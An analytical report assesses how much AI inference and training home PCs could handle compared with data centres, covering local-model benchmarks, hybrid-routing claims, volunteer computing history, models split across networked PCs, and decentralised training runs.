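Long answers reduce the size of the model a PC can run. Epoch AI puts the RTX 5090's limit at about 40 billion parameters, assuming 8,000 tokens of context. But reasoning models write long working notes before they answer, and some average 20,000 tokens of output. At that length, the cache that holds the context grows from about 7 GB to 16 GB, leaving room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters.

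A small number of PCs can run much larger models. NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a desktop with 128 GB of memory, costs $4,699, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia says 'local AI is here'*, and manufacturers planned laptops with the same chip for autumn 2026. Models for machines of this size have improved quickly. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that the best model for a 128 GB MacBook Pro scored 10 in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several tests. The 2026 model fits only when compressed to around 2 bits per weight, so its real score on the laptop may be lower.

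Edge0 (2026), a developer of on-device AI, says its 145-billion-parameter model runs on a laptop with a peak of 29 GB of memory and generates more than 80 tokens a second. Fitting the whole model in 29 GB would leave only 1.6 bits per weight, even with no memory set aside for the cache, so either the compression is extreme or part of the model stays on the drive. The favourable comparisons with cloud models are the company's own, and most PCs have less than 29 GB of memory.

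### How many queries local models can answer

The largest test of local models on real queries is in the same Stanford study that measured the energy use of Macs and data-centre chips. Saad-Falcon and colleagues assembled about 1.04 million queries. Half are prompts that people typed into ChatGPT, from the public WildChat collection. Another 500,000 come from NaturalReasoning, a dataset of difficult questions, mostly in science and mathematics. The rest are multiple-choice exam questions: 12,000 from MMLU Pro, which tests broad knowledge, and 26,500 from SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level subjects. They removed duplicates, unintelligible prompts, chats in languages other than English and anything longer than 32,000 characters. Every query is a single question with no follow-up.

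They ran more than 20 local models from the Qwen3, GPT-OSS, Gemma 3 and Granite 4.0 families and compared them with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model counted as local if it had at most 20 billion active parameters, however much memory it needed.

Grading depended on the type of query. The exam questions have an answer key. For NaturalReasoning, a language model checked each response against a reference answer. Chats rarely have one correct answer, so a judge model compared each reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a leading open-weight model of 2025, and a win or a tie counted as success.

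| Test | Best single local model | Best local model for each query | Best single cloud model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 89.2% | 97.8% | 89.5% |
| NaturalReasoning | 67.3% | 88.3% | 82.9% |
| MMLU Pro | 80.3% | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| SuperGPQA | 50.5% | 77.0% | 66.5% |

The study's best-known result, that local models can answer 88.7% of queries, corresponds to the middle column. A query counts as answered if at least one of the 20-odd models got it right. The 88.7% figure is close to the simple average of the four scores, so 12,000 exam questions carry as much weight in it as 500,000 chats.

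No PC owner could achieve 88.7% with today's software, because nobody knows in advance which model will be right. Having many models try each question also rewards luck. MMLU Pro questions have up to ten options, and if 20 models guessed at random on a ten-option question, at least one would be right 88% of the time. Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge this selection effect when they report that local models beat cloud models on three of the four tests. They say they also chose the best cloud model for each query, but their cloud score on each reasoning test is identical to that of the best single cloud model. In comparisons between single models, the cloud is 7 to 16 points ahead on the three tests with known answers.

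The best single local model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 71.3% of queries. That figure is more realistic, but the model's 120 billion weights take up about 60 GB at 4 bits each, so it doesn't fit on a common PC either. Among models that do, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 67% across the four tests, Qwen3-14B 60%, Qwen3-8B about 58% and Qwen3-4B 50%. The owner of a PC with 16 GB of graphics memory can therefore expect about two-thirds of these queries to succeed, compared with about 58% for 8 GB.

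The study also reports that the share of queries answered rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025. Some of the gain in 2025 came from using a larger model, which needs a bigger machine: the 2024 model has 8 billion parameters and the 2025 model has 120 billion. But most of the progress since 2023 did not depend on larger models. GPT-OSS-20B answered nearly three times as many queries as the 2023 model, the 47-billion-parameter Mixtral-8x7B, with less than half the memory.

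The study's figures for NaturalReasoning conflict. An appendix gives 63.0% rather than 88.3%, although both figures count a problem as solved if at least one local model solves it. With the lower figure, the average across the four tests would be about 83%. In a simulation that used only four smaller models, coverage was 80.7%.

The chat scores are the least reliable part of the study. GPT-5 succeeded on 81.9% of chats, seven points below GPT-OSS-120B and less than five above GPT-OSS-20B. On the tests with known answers, however, GPT-5 beat GPT-OSS-120B by 8 to 18 points. Either most chats are too easy to separate good models from excellent ones, or the judge's scores reflected something other than ability. The study identifies the judge as GPT-4o in one place and Qwen3-235B in another. If it was Qwen3-235B, it was comparing other models' replies with its own.

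The reference replies are also out of date. Fewer local replies would win or tie against the best models of late 2026, although a better model couldn't improve much on an adequate birthday message.

### Tests with several steps

The agent tests used in the earlier energy comparison also measured accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants that use tools, and 80 from TerminalBench, which tests work at the command line. They ran open-weight models on the Mac and on the server with eight H100s.

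MiniMax-M2.5, the strongest model tested on the Mac, completed 14.2% of the GAIA tasks there and 16.4% on the server. It completed 37.5% of the TerminalBench tasks on the Mac and 39.7% on the server, while GPT-OSS-120B completed 28.2% and 30.4%. The differences between the Mac and the server are smaller than the margins of error.

The experiment compares two machines running the same models, with the Mac's copies compressed to fit. It suggests that compression does little damage to agents. The researchers tested no closed models, so it doesn't show how local models compare with the best closed ones. A Mac that fails six out of seven GAIA tasks can't take over much agent work from data centres. The Mac was also about 11 times slower on GAIA, at 52 seconds per query against less than five. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check, and 245 tasks are too few to support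 more than that.

### From queries to data-centre load

Even if PCs could answer 88.7% of all queries, they would remove less than 88.7% of the load, because the remaining queries need more computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that on GB200 and GB300 chips, a request with a 25,000-token prompt uses about 3.3 times as much capacity as one with an 8,000-token prompt, and a request with a 128,000-token prompt uses 40 times as much. Prompts for coding agents average roughly 25,000 tokens, and long coding sessions can run to several hundred thousand.

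Suppose 88.7% of requests are easy and have 8,000-token prompts, and the other 11.3% are hard and longer. The table shows the easy requests' share of the data centres' load.

| Length of the hard requests | Easy requests use the same large model | Easy requests use a model six times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tokens | 70% | 28% |
| 128,000 tokens | 16% | 3% |

The mix is hypothetical because no AI company publishes its real one. Most chat prompts are also much shorter than 8,000 tokens, which would reduce every figure in the table. But the example shows that the same 88.7% of queries could make up most of the load or almost none of it.

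The heaviest users already use far more AI than ordinary ones. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. If there were 25 prompt tokens for each output token, that is about a million output tokens per employee per day. Someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day and gets 300-word answers uses about 8,000 output tokens, so the Meta employee uses roughly 125 times as many. An RTX 5060 Ti would need more than four hours to generate the employee's million tokens.

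The Stanford study's chat prompts date from 2024 or before, when agents were rare, and it excludes long documents, images and audio. Its estimate of what PCs could do applies to ordinary chatbot users, who are still numerous, but is a poor guide to the fastest-growing part of demand.

### The claim that PCs would multiply answers two- to fourfold

Dunnmon and colleagues argue that hybrid inference, in which a router sends easy queries to PCs and hard ones to data centres, would let the United States answer roughly two to four times as many chat and reasoning queries. A footnote to their essay gives the model behind the claim.

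In the baseline, data centres answer every query with Qwen3-235B. In the hybrid system, PCs answer the easy queries with GPT-OSS-20B, which needs about 6.1 times less arithmetic (3.6 billion active parameters against 22 billion). Let α be the share of queries that go to PCs and L the capacity of PCs as a fraction of data-centre capacity. Then:

queries answered, relative to the baseline = the smaller of 1 ÷ (1 − α) and 6.1 × L ÷ α

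The first limit applies when data centres are full. If half the queries go to PCs, for example, data centres can accept twice as many in total. The second applies when the PCs are full. Dunnmon and colleagues set L at 35–40% and assume that a perfect router would send 88.7% of queries to PCs. A router with 60% accuracy sends 60% of that share. With L at 37.5%, the formula gives these results:

| Router accuracy | Share of queries on PCs | Data-centre limit | PC limit | Result |
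|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 53% | 2.1× | 4.3× | 2.1× |
| 80% | 71% | 3.4× | 3.2× | 3.2× |
| 100% | 89% | 8.8× | 2.6× | 2.6× |

These match the published figures. The perfect router does worse than the one with 80% accuracy because the formula assigns every easy query to a PC, even when the PCs are full and the data centres have room. An operator who sent only about 70% of queries to PCs would get 3.3 times the baseline.

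### The same queries without PCs

The baseline assumes that data centres use the large model for everything. If they answered the easy queries with GPT-OSS-20B and the rest with Qwen3-235B, without any help from PCs, the result would be:

queries answered, relative to the baseline = 1 ÷ (1 − α + α ÷ 6.1)

The last two columns of the next table show that system with PCs added. Data centres handle any easy queries that exceed the PCs' capacity.

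| Router accuracy | Published hybrid result | Both models in data centres, no PCs | The same, plus PCs | Gain from the PCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.1× | 1.8× | 2.1× | 19% |
| 80% | 3.2× | 2.5× | 3.4× | 37.5% |
| 100% | 2.6× | 3.9× | 5.3× | 37.5% |

Most of the promised gain comes from using smaller models. Data centres with a perfect router would do better alone than the published hybrid system. PCs can add at most their share of the arithmetic, 37.5% here, and they add less with a poor router because too few easy queries reach them.

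Correcting the speed of the PCs reduces the gain further, because the corrected American ratio of about 13% limits the gain to about 13%. With that ratio, the published formula gives 1.5, 1.1 and 0.9 times the baseline, and the 0.9 would mean that a perfect router reduces the number of answers.

Batching matters even more. If each PC serves only its owner while data centres run full batches, American PCs would produce about 1% to 2% as many tokens as American data centres could have produced with the same 14-billion-parameter model at the end of 2025. The gain would also be about 1% to 2%.

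The coverage assumption is also too generous. The 88.7% comes from picking the best of more than 20 models for each query, but the calculation gives the PCs only GPT-OSS-20B, which scored 67% on average. Using that score changes the published results from 2.1, 3.2 and 2.6 to about 1.7, 2.1 and 3.0. The formula also assumes that routers make only one kind of mistake, which is sending easy queries to a data centre. A real router will also send some hard queries to the small model. The user then gets a bad answer unless something catches the mistake, in which case a data centre has to answer the query anyway and the PC's work is wasted.

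AI companies already have strong reasons to use small models in their own data centres. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT included a router that chose between a faster model and a slower reasoning model. The baseline in Dunnmon and colleagues' essay, in which a large model answers every query, was therefore out of date before they published it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Epoch AI expects that if demand outgrows data-centre capacity, everyday users will move to cheaper, smaller models and companies will reserve the largest ones for work such as coding.

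A model that needs half as much arithmetic doubles the number of answers that both PCs and data centres can produce, so the ratio between them stays the same. But better small models also widen the range of work that can run on a PC, by an amount that depends on how quickly they catch up with large ones.

### How far PC models trail the frontier

In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models that run on a single top-end gaming card match the best models overall from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch selected the leading models of up to 28 billion parameters while the RTX 4090 was the best card, and up to 40 billion after the RTX 5090 replaced it. It then fitted one trend line to these models' scores and another to those of the best models overall, and measured the average gap between the lines.

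The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro and 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On LM Arena, where people choose between two anonymous replies, it was 12.4 months. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks the real lag is years.

The choice of measure explains some of the disagreement. GPT-OSS-20B, released in August 2025, scored 49 on the Artificial Analysis index. The first frontier model in Epoch AI's data to pass that score was OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, eight months earlier. On LM Arena, GPT-OSS-20B was rated 1,330, which GPT-4o had passed in May 2024, 15 months earlier. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag on real work may be longer than either figure.

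The type of PC also matters, since few people own an RTX 5090 and most gaming cards have much less memory. But benchmark scores don't show a large penalty for smaller cards. An 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored 42 in May 2025, just below the 43 that OpenAI's o1-mini scored in September 2024. If models on an ordinary PC really are years behind, it must be in work that such tests measure badly.

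Brundage's view is easier to defend if the question is how long a PC will take to match today's frontier models. Epoch AI instead asked how old the frontier models are that a PC can match today. The wait could be longer than that lag because large models now do things that small ones may struggle to copy, such as hours of autonomous work with long contexts. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecasts that a single RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM 5.2, a large open-weight model, in about 18 months. GLM 5.2 was not itself at the frontier. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models of any size have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Adding those four months to Osman's 18 gives almost two years, though this is for the best gaming card and relies on a forecast by someone who promotes local AI.

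The newest direct data on PC-sized models is from April 2026. Engadget reports that Qwen3.5 27B then scored 42 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with GPT-5 at its medium setting. GPT-5 was eight months old at the time and did better at higher settings, so the lag was eight months or a little more, which is within Epoch AI's range. The leading cloud models had reached 57 by then. These scores are not comparable with those from 2025, which come from a different version of the index.

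More recent measurements cover open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about 7 months in September 2026 on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, and at 6 to 7 months in October for cybersecurity. A PC can't run anything better than the best open-weight model, so PCs lag by at least this much in those areas.

A lag of 8 to 12 months seems right for a top gaming card on test questions. For long agentic tasks on an ordinary PC, a lag of two years or more is plausible, but nobody has measured it well. The two estimates are compatible because they cover different tasks and hardware, and the longer one is more relevant to the work that is filling data centres. The lag hardly matters for everyday requests, such as summarising a letter, that last year's models could already handle well.

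### Work that suits a PC

PCs are best suited to short, self-contained AI jobs where mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (Lasn, 2026) tested three sizes of Gemma 4 on a MacBook Pro with 36 GB of memory, using 138 checks with answers written in advance. All three were nearly perfect at choosing the right software tool and at pulling names, dates and similar details out of sentences. They also wrote most short programming functions correctly. The smallest model was much less reliable at precise work, passing 7 of 12 arithmetic and logic questions and only 2 of 6 tests of text-matching patterns.

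Bigger models did only slightly better on the routine jobs. With reasoning turned off, the smallest model passed 80 of the 87 checks that all three models attempted, and the largest passed 84. Turning reasoning on helped the smallest model answer database questions but hurt the largest at programming, where it wrote five correct functions in 14 minutes instead of ten in 51 seconds. These are one developer's results on a few dozen tasks, so small differences mean little, but the failures at precise work are large enough to take seriously.

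The Stanford study found a similar divide between subjects. Together, local models handled more than 93% of queries in creative fields but about 60% in architecture and engineering. Almost half the WildChat prompts concerned arts, design, entertainment or media, which partly explains why the chat scores are so high. The local models failed to solve 95% of the hardest reasoning problems, which made up about a sixth of the sample that the researchers graded by difficulty.

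Privacy and convenience can matter more to owners than the quality of the model. A local model can search medical records or draft a reply to a solicitor without sending anything to a company, and it works without an internet connection. PCs also suit overnight jobs, which they can run in batches. Adel El Hallak, who manages AI products at NVIDIA and has an interest in selling the hardware, told Tom's Guide about leaving a DGX Spark running at home overnight.

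Hybrid products are beginning to appear. The search company Perplexity sells a system for the DGX Spark that starts every task on the owner's machine and asks permission before it sends a difficult step to the cloud. Asking the owner instead of using a fully automatic router protects privacy, but it won't scale to thousands of small decisions a day.

Other programs can leave too little memory for a model, even on a well-equipped PC. During Lasn's tests, a machine with 36 GB had only 6 to 11 GB free. Loading a 10 GB model made the operating system shut down some of the other programs, and Lasn had to leave the larger models out of the last six groups of tests. A PC is most useful as a source of AI compute when its owner is away, but the owner usually isn't asking it questions then, so somebody else would have to send it work.

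## What networks of home computers have achieved

Volunteer projects have used other people's idle PCs since the late 1990s. The owner installs a program that downloads a small job, runs it in the background and uploads the result. These projects are the best evidence of how many owners will lend their machines, for how long, and for what kinds of work.

### Folding@home's peak in 2020

Folding@home, founded in 2000, simulates how proteins move. Its researchers cut each simulation into pieces that PCs can run without communicating with each other. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021) report in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* that the project grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in under three months after it turned to the coronavirus in early 2020. They think people joined because it gave them something to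 do when they felt helpless. Strait (2020) reports in *Folding@home's fight against COVID-19 enlists big tech, gamers, pro soccer* that large technology companies helped as well as gamers, so not all the hardware was in homes.

In April 2020 Folding@home's website showed a peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 2.43 exaFLOPS. This figure is too high to compare with AI chips because it counts "x86" operations, the number an ordinary processor would need to get the same result. A GPU can calculate an exponential in one operation, but Folding@home's *FLOPS* page explains that the x86 count treats it as 20. Counting this way roughly doubles the total. In the project's figures for 25 March 2020, published by AnandTech, about 436,000 GPUs and 594,000 processors provided 1.55 exaFLOPS by the x86 count and 0.77 by the operations they actually performed.

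The website also counted every machine that had returned work in the previous 50 days, whether or not it was still running. Zimmerman and colleagues used a three-day window and conservative speed estimates for each device. They estimated about 280,000 GPUs and 1.01 exaFLOPS by the x86 count, or about 0.5 actual exaFLOPS under their assumptions.

An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 67 trillion at 32 bits, so the peak converts as follows:

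| Way of counting the peak | ExaFLOPS | H100s at 16 bits | H100s at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website, x86 operations | 2.43 | 2,500 | 36,000 |
| Website, actual operations | about 1.2 | 1,200 | 18,000 |
| Zimmerman and colleagues, actual operations | about 0.5 | 500 | 7,500 |

Even the largest of these figures is less than 0.1% of the roughly 40 million H100e that chip designers had sold to data centres by autumn 2026. The 32-bit column is the fairer comparison for protein simulations, which mostly use 32-bit arithmetic. Neither column measures how much AI work these PCs could have done, because many gaming cards have separate matrix units that are much faster at lower precision. An estimate based on the number of cards avoids that problem. If 436,000 GPUs joined a network today and each matched an RTX 4060, they would provide about 26,000 H100e, or 0.07% of the data-centre stock.

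Some of the machines also sat idle for lack of jobs. In *Over 2 exaflops!*, an April 2020 thread on the project's forum, one volunteer noted that the servers were handing out at most 130,000 jobs an hour, too few to keep even 1.5 exaFLOPS busy. The same thread records an early drop to 2.19 exaFLOPS. By the end of October 2025, the total was about 0.025 exaFLOPS by the x86 count, which was 1% of the peak and well below the roughly 0.09 exaFLOPS the project had before the pandemic.

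Members of the forum blame electricity bills for the fall. In *Historical TFLOPS stats*, a thread from 2025, one long-standing volunteer recalls that enthusiasm lasted about a month, until the first bills came. Another estimates that the project has had 8,000 to 12,000 active users since the pandemic. These are volunteers' impressions, but the fall itself is not in doubt, and it happened even though the project's cause was unusually popular.

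### How many owners take part, and for how many hours

The most detailed data on how often home computers are available comes from SETI@home, which searched radio-telescope recordings for signs of extraterrestrial technology. It ran on BOINC, a free program that many volunteer projects share. *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing*, by Anderson and Fedak, analysed 331,785 machines that had recently completed work for the project in February 2006. On the average machine, BOINC was running 81% of the time and the owner's settings allowed it to compute for 84% of that time, so it could compute for about 16 hours a day.

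Other losses reduced the useful capacity further. Other programs took about 10% of the processor's time, some volunteers divided their machines among several projects, and the researchers allowed for running every job twice to catch errors. Multiplying the factors gives the fraction of the hardware's capacity that SETI@home could use:

0.81 × 0.84 × 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.5 = 0.28

Even 28% may be too high. The hardware had a combined speed of 535 teraFLOPS, so the formula gives about 150 teraFLOPS, but the paper's conclusion reports a sustained rate of 95.5 teraFLOPS, or 18% of the combined speed.

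The figure of 16 hours a day comes from volunteers, many of them enthusiasts with several machines. A typical laptop is probably available for less time, because its owner closes the lid at night. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019), written by the program's creator, gives a lower figure from later studies, with desktops available about 60% of the time, or roughly 14 hours a day.

Recruiting machines is a much bigger obstacle than getting enough hours from each one. In 2006, about a million machines took part in volunteer computing, or 0.1% of the world's PCs. Anderson and Fedak thought that share could grow 10 or 100 times larger. By 2018 it had fallen, with about 700,000 active devices out of more than 2 billion PCs. Machines also dropped out, and those that left SETI@home had stayed for an average of 91 days.

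Anderson estimates the near-term potential of volunteer computing at hundreds of exaFLOPS. The estimate assumes 5% to 10% of owners would take part, the share of people who join after learning about volunteer computing, but most people never learn about it. The actual throughput of volunteer computing projects in 2018 was 0.093 exaFLOPS, thousands of times less.

Applying these rates to the central estimate for the world's PCs, which have 32% of data centres' peak arithmetic, gives the following:

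| Share of PCs taking part | Time available | Ratio to data-centre capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 32% |
| 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 10% | 60% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 60% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 0.02% |

The last row is somewhat harsh, because volunteers tend to own better machines than other people. If every volunteer had a mid-range gaming card, the ratio would be about 0.13%.

These limits apply only to PCs that run computations for somebody else. An owner who runs a model for personal use doesn't need to be recruited, and an employer can enrol thousands of office PCs with one decision.

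### Splitting a model across several PCs

If an AI model fits on one PC, a network can send each PC a complete question and receive a complete answer, much as Folding@home sends out work units. The PC downloads several gigabytes of weights once, and after that it only needs to send and receive text. The network has to split the model across PCs only when it is too large for any one of them.

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer transforms the output of the one below. Suppose three PCs share a model with 60 layers. The first stores layers 1 to 20, the second 21 to 40 and the third 41 to 60. The user's computer converts the latest token into a list of numbers and sends it to the first PC. That PC runs its 20 layers and sends the result, usually a few kilobytes, to the second, which runs its own layers and sends its result to the third. The user's computer turns the third PC's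 output into the next token, and the process repeats.

The second PC can't begin until the first has finished, and nobody can start on the next token until the current one is known. For a single user, most of the machines are therefore waiting at any moment. If n machines share the model and each message takes d seconds to arrive:

time per token = total computing time + (n + 1) × d

Network delays added up in a test of Petals, an early system of this kind. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023) describes running the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three older data-centre GPUs over a simulated network. With almost no delay, the system produced 2.29 tokens a second, or one every 437 milliseconds. With a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds, it produced 1.57 a second, or one every 637 milliseconds. The extra 200 milliseconds match four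 one-way trips of 50 milliseconds each: one from the user to the first machine, two between machines, and one back to the user.

Faster chips would help only to a limited extent, because a network delay of 200 milliseconds per token would limit output to five tokens a second even if the cards were infinitely fast. Three RTX 5060 Ti cards could hold the same model at 4 bits and read its 35 GB of weights in about 78 milliseconds. That would give nearly 13 tokens a second without the delay, but 3.6 with it.

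Larger models need longer chains. Kimi K2.6, with 500 GB of weights, would need at least 34 of these cards. At 50 milliseconds a trip, each token would spend 1.75 seconds on the network, and an 800-token answer would take 23 minutes. Choosing machines in the same city could cut the delay to perhaps 5 milliseconds a trip, but the network would then need 34 willing owners in that city.

### Why total output suffers less

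While one user's token is travelling between machines, a machine can work on another user's. It can also batch many users' tokens and send them across the network together. Delay then slows each answer but has much less effect on how many tokens the network processes.

In the Petals test, at the same connection speed, the 100-millisecond delay cut single-user speed by 31% but cut throughput by only 8% when the system processed 64 texts at once. The 8% figure is for reading existing text, which is easier to batch than writing new text.

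Batching also slows communication over home connections, because each message carries data for every user in the batch. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, measured communication times using three RTX 5090 machines in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. The machines ran a 30-billion-parameter model for 32 requests at once. Each message was 416 kilobytes and took about 44 milliseconds to send over the slower of the two links. Communication took up 57% of the inference time, compared with 18% when the machines were in one data centre.

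Chen and colleagues developed BloomBee, which tries to reduce the delay from sending data between machines. It moves part of the key-value cache to ordinary memory, so that fewer machines can hold the model, and it compresses messages without losing information. It also splits each batch, so that a GPU can work on one part while another is in transit. Speculative decoding, which works well on a single PC, initially made the network slower because all the guessed tokens had to cross the internet. BloomBee therefore discards unpromising guesses before sending them. It increased throughput by up to 1.76 times compared with earlier systems. It is intended for work that can wait, such as processing large collections of documents.

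| System | Model | Machines | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petals, 2022 | BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 14 servers in homes and universities, Europe and North America | 0.83 tokens/s for one user |
| Petals, 2023 | Llama 2, 70 billion | 3 data-centre GPUs, simulated 100 ms round trip | 1.57 tokens/s for one user |
| Petals, tested by Chen and colleagues | LLaMA, 30 billion | 3 RTX 5090 machines in three US states | about 10 tokens/s for each of 32 users (calculated from the time per step) |
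| Parallax, 2025 | Qwen3, 32 billion | 5 RTX 5090 and 2 RTX 4090 machines | 0.40 requests/s in total |

The first row comes from Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022), in *Petals*. They considered about one token a second fast enough for many interactive uses. It was several times faster than loading the model piece by piece from a single computer's main memory. Today a 14-billion-parameter model on one mid-range gaming card runs dozens of times faster than Petals did and gives far better answers than BLOOM did.

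The last row needs more caution. Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Parallax* up to 3.6 times the throughput of a rival system. Their test machines, which they describe as "real volunteer nodes", were in data centres, with an average delay of only 10 milliseconds between them. Several of the researchers work at Gradient, which develops Parallax. The result shows that careful scheduling helps, but it is weak evidence of how the system would perform over home connections or when volunteers switch their machines off.

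Compression also reduces the need to split models across machines. At 4 bits, the 30-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues spread over three machines fits on a single RTX 5090, which could in theory generate about 110 tokens a second for one user. Owners gain from joining their machines only if they need a model too large for any one of them, and those models have to be split across the most machines.

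Office PCs may be a better prospect, since delays on a local network are around a millisecond or less. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) adapts the method to the graphics units built into Intel's processors. But these machines have little memory bandwidth, and splitting a model across them does not let any one machine read its memory faster.

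### Machines that disappear

When a PC leaves the network in the middle of an answer, its part of the key-value cache is lost. In Petals, the user's computer keeps a copy of everything it sent to each part of the chain so that the cache can be rebuilt. If a machine drops out, the user's computer finds another that holds the same layers and sends it the saved inputs, which the replacement uses to rebuild the missing part. The other machines don't have to repeat their work.

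The Petals developers tested this with a smaller model on four GPUs, making a random fraction of the messages fail. For texts of 1,024 tokens, the results in tokens per second were:

| Chance that a message fails | Start again after a failure | Petals' recovery method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.5 | 10.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.48 | 7.76 |
| 1% | Did not finish in an hour | 2.17 |

Starting again works badly because a text of this length needs about 4,000 messages. If each message has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that all of them succeed is under 2%.

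Recovery also requires spare machines. Suppose a model is split across 22 PCs, the number Borzunov and colleagues calculate for BLOOM on cards with 8 GB, and each PC is available 60% of the time. If their absences are independent, all 22 are available together about once in 76,000 attempts. For a 99% chance that at least one copy of every part is online, about nine PCs must hold each part. The extra copies can serve other users, but the network needs about 200 PCs to run even one copy of the model this reliably.

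### Strangers who cheat or look

An anonymous PC may return a wrong answer because its hardware is faulty or its owner is cheating. BOINC normally sends each job to two unrelated machines and accepts the result if their answers agree. If they don't, it sends the job to a third. This at least halves the network's capacity. Anderson describes a version that duplicates less work, in which BOINC keeps a record for each machine and checks it less often as its run of correct results gets longer. The extra computing then falls close to zero, even with some malicious volunteers.

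Agreement between machines is harder to define for language models, because two GPUs can round a calculation slightly differently, which may change one token and therefore everything after it. BOINC handles similar problems in physics by comparing results only between machines of the same type. Language models also allow a quicker check, which is to run the finished answer through the model in a single pass, as if it were a prompt, and see whether the model would plausibly have produced those tokens. An RTX 5060 Ti processes prompt tokens about 18 times faster than it generates new ones, so checking every answer would add about 6% to the work. Prime Intellect, a company that organises decentralised training, used this kind of check in one of its training runs.

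Nobody has a way to protect privacy with comparably low overhead. The machine with a model's first layers receives numbers that correspond directly to the user's words, and researchers have shown that they can often reconstruct text from the values passed between later layers. Encrypting the connection keeps outsiders from reading the data, but the PC must decrypt it before calculating, so the PC's owner can still inspect it. Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 have a mode that hides data from the machine's operator, but gaming cards don't. Sending a medical question to strangers' PCs therefore gives up the privacy that makes local models attractive. Public documents and synthetic data are safer to process on such a network.

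### Training over the internet

Training is harder to distribute than inference because all the machines have to keep adjusting the same weights. In the simplest method, every machine has a full copy of the model and works on different text. After each batch, each machine sends its proposed adjustments, called gradients, to the others. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, each exchange for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days. The model needed roughly 235,000 exchanges, so training it this way would take about 5,000 years.

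A training method called DiLoCo cuts traffic between machines up to 500-fold, with only a small loss of quality, by having each machine make up to 500 updates on its own before sharing the combined result. The loss grows with the number of machines. Using eight machines instead of one is like losing a third of the computing power. If that pattern continued, 10,000 machines would need six times as much computing as a single data centre to reach the same quality. Compressing the gradients reduces traffic further but also lowers quality somewhat.

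Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from 2024, used both techniques. Its machines worked independently for about 38 minutes, then spent 7 minutes synchronising. The run took 6 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs used about a thousandth as much computing as the biggest centralised ones, such as xAI's Grok 4.

The company's next project, INTELLECT-2, used reinforcement learning, which suits scattered machines better. In this method, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to favour the best ones. More than 800 machines generated attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model, using about four times as much computing as the machines that adjusted the weights. The generating machines could use a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they didn't have to wait for each update.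 But Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised cluster.

The largest active network that Epoch AI found in December 2025 was Templar, run by Covenant AI, with an effective speed of 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. That is equivalent to about 1,500 H100s on Epoch AI's assumptions about utilisation. A leading data centre could reach about 3 × 10²⁰ operations per second, over 300 times as much. Covenant AI was then training a 72-billion-parameter model, which it finished in March 2026 after about 1.1 trillion tokens. The training took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 but no more than the largest decentralised runs Epoch AI had already counted.

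### How much of the training hardware was in homes

Home computers have probably contributed very little to decentralised AI training, although there is no public count. Ordinary training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weights, the gradients and the running averages that guide each update. A full copy of a 10-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 160 GB, and a 72-billion-parameter one takes more than a terabyte. INTELLECT-1's contributors supplied servers with eight H100s each, and Templar's participants also need data-centre GPUs. These networks are decentralised because many separate parties supply the servers, but most of the servers are in professional facilities.

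INTELLECT-2 was more open to smaller contributors, since generating attempts takes much less memory than training. Even so, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 GB at 16 bits per parameter, twice the memory of an RTX 5090. Pluralis Research offers a better example of training on home hardware. It divides a model's layers among machines so that none has to hold the whole model, and it has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model through a volunteer network. Gaming cards can evidently take part in training, but at a scale that adds almost nothing to the world's AI compute.

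### Whether decentralised training can catch up

The compute used in decentralised training runs has grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year, compared with about 5-fold a year for the largest centralised runs. If both trends continued from the end of 2025, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doesn't expect this, because it doubts that the networks can gather enough hardware, and it forecasts that they won't catch up this decade.

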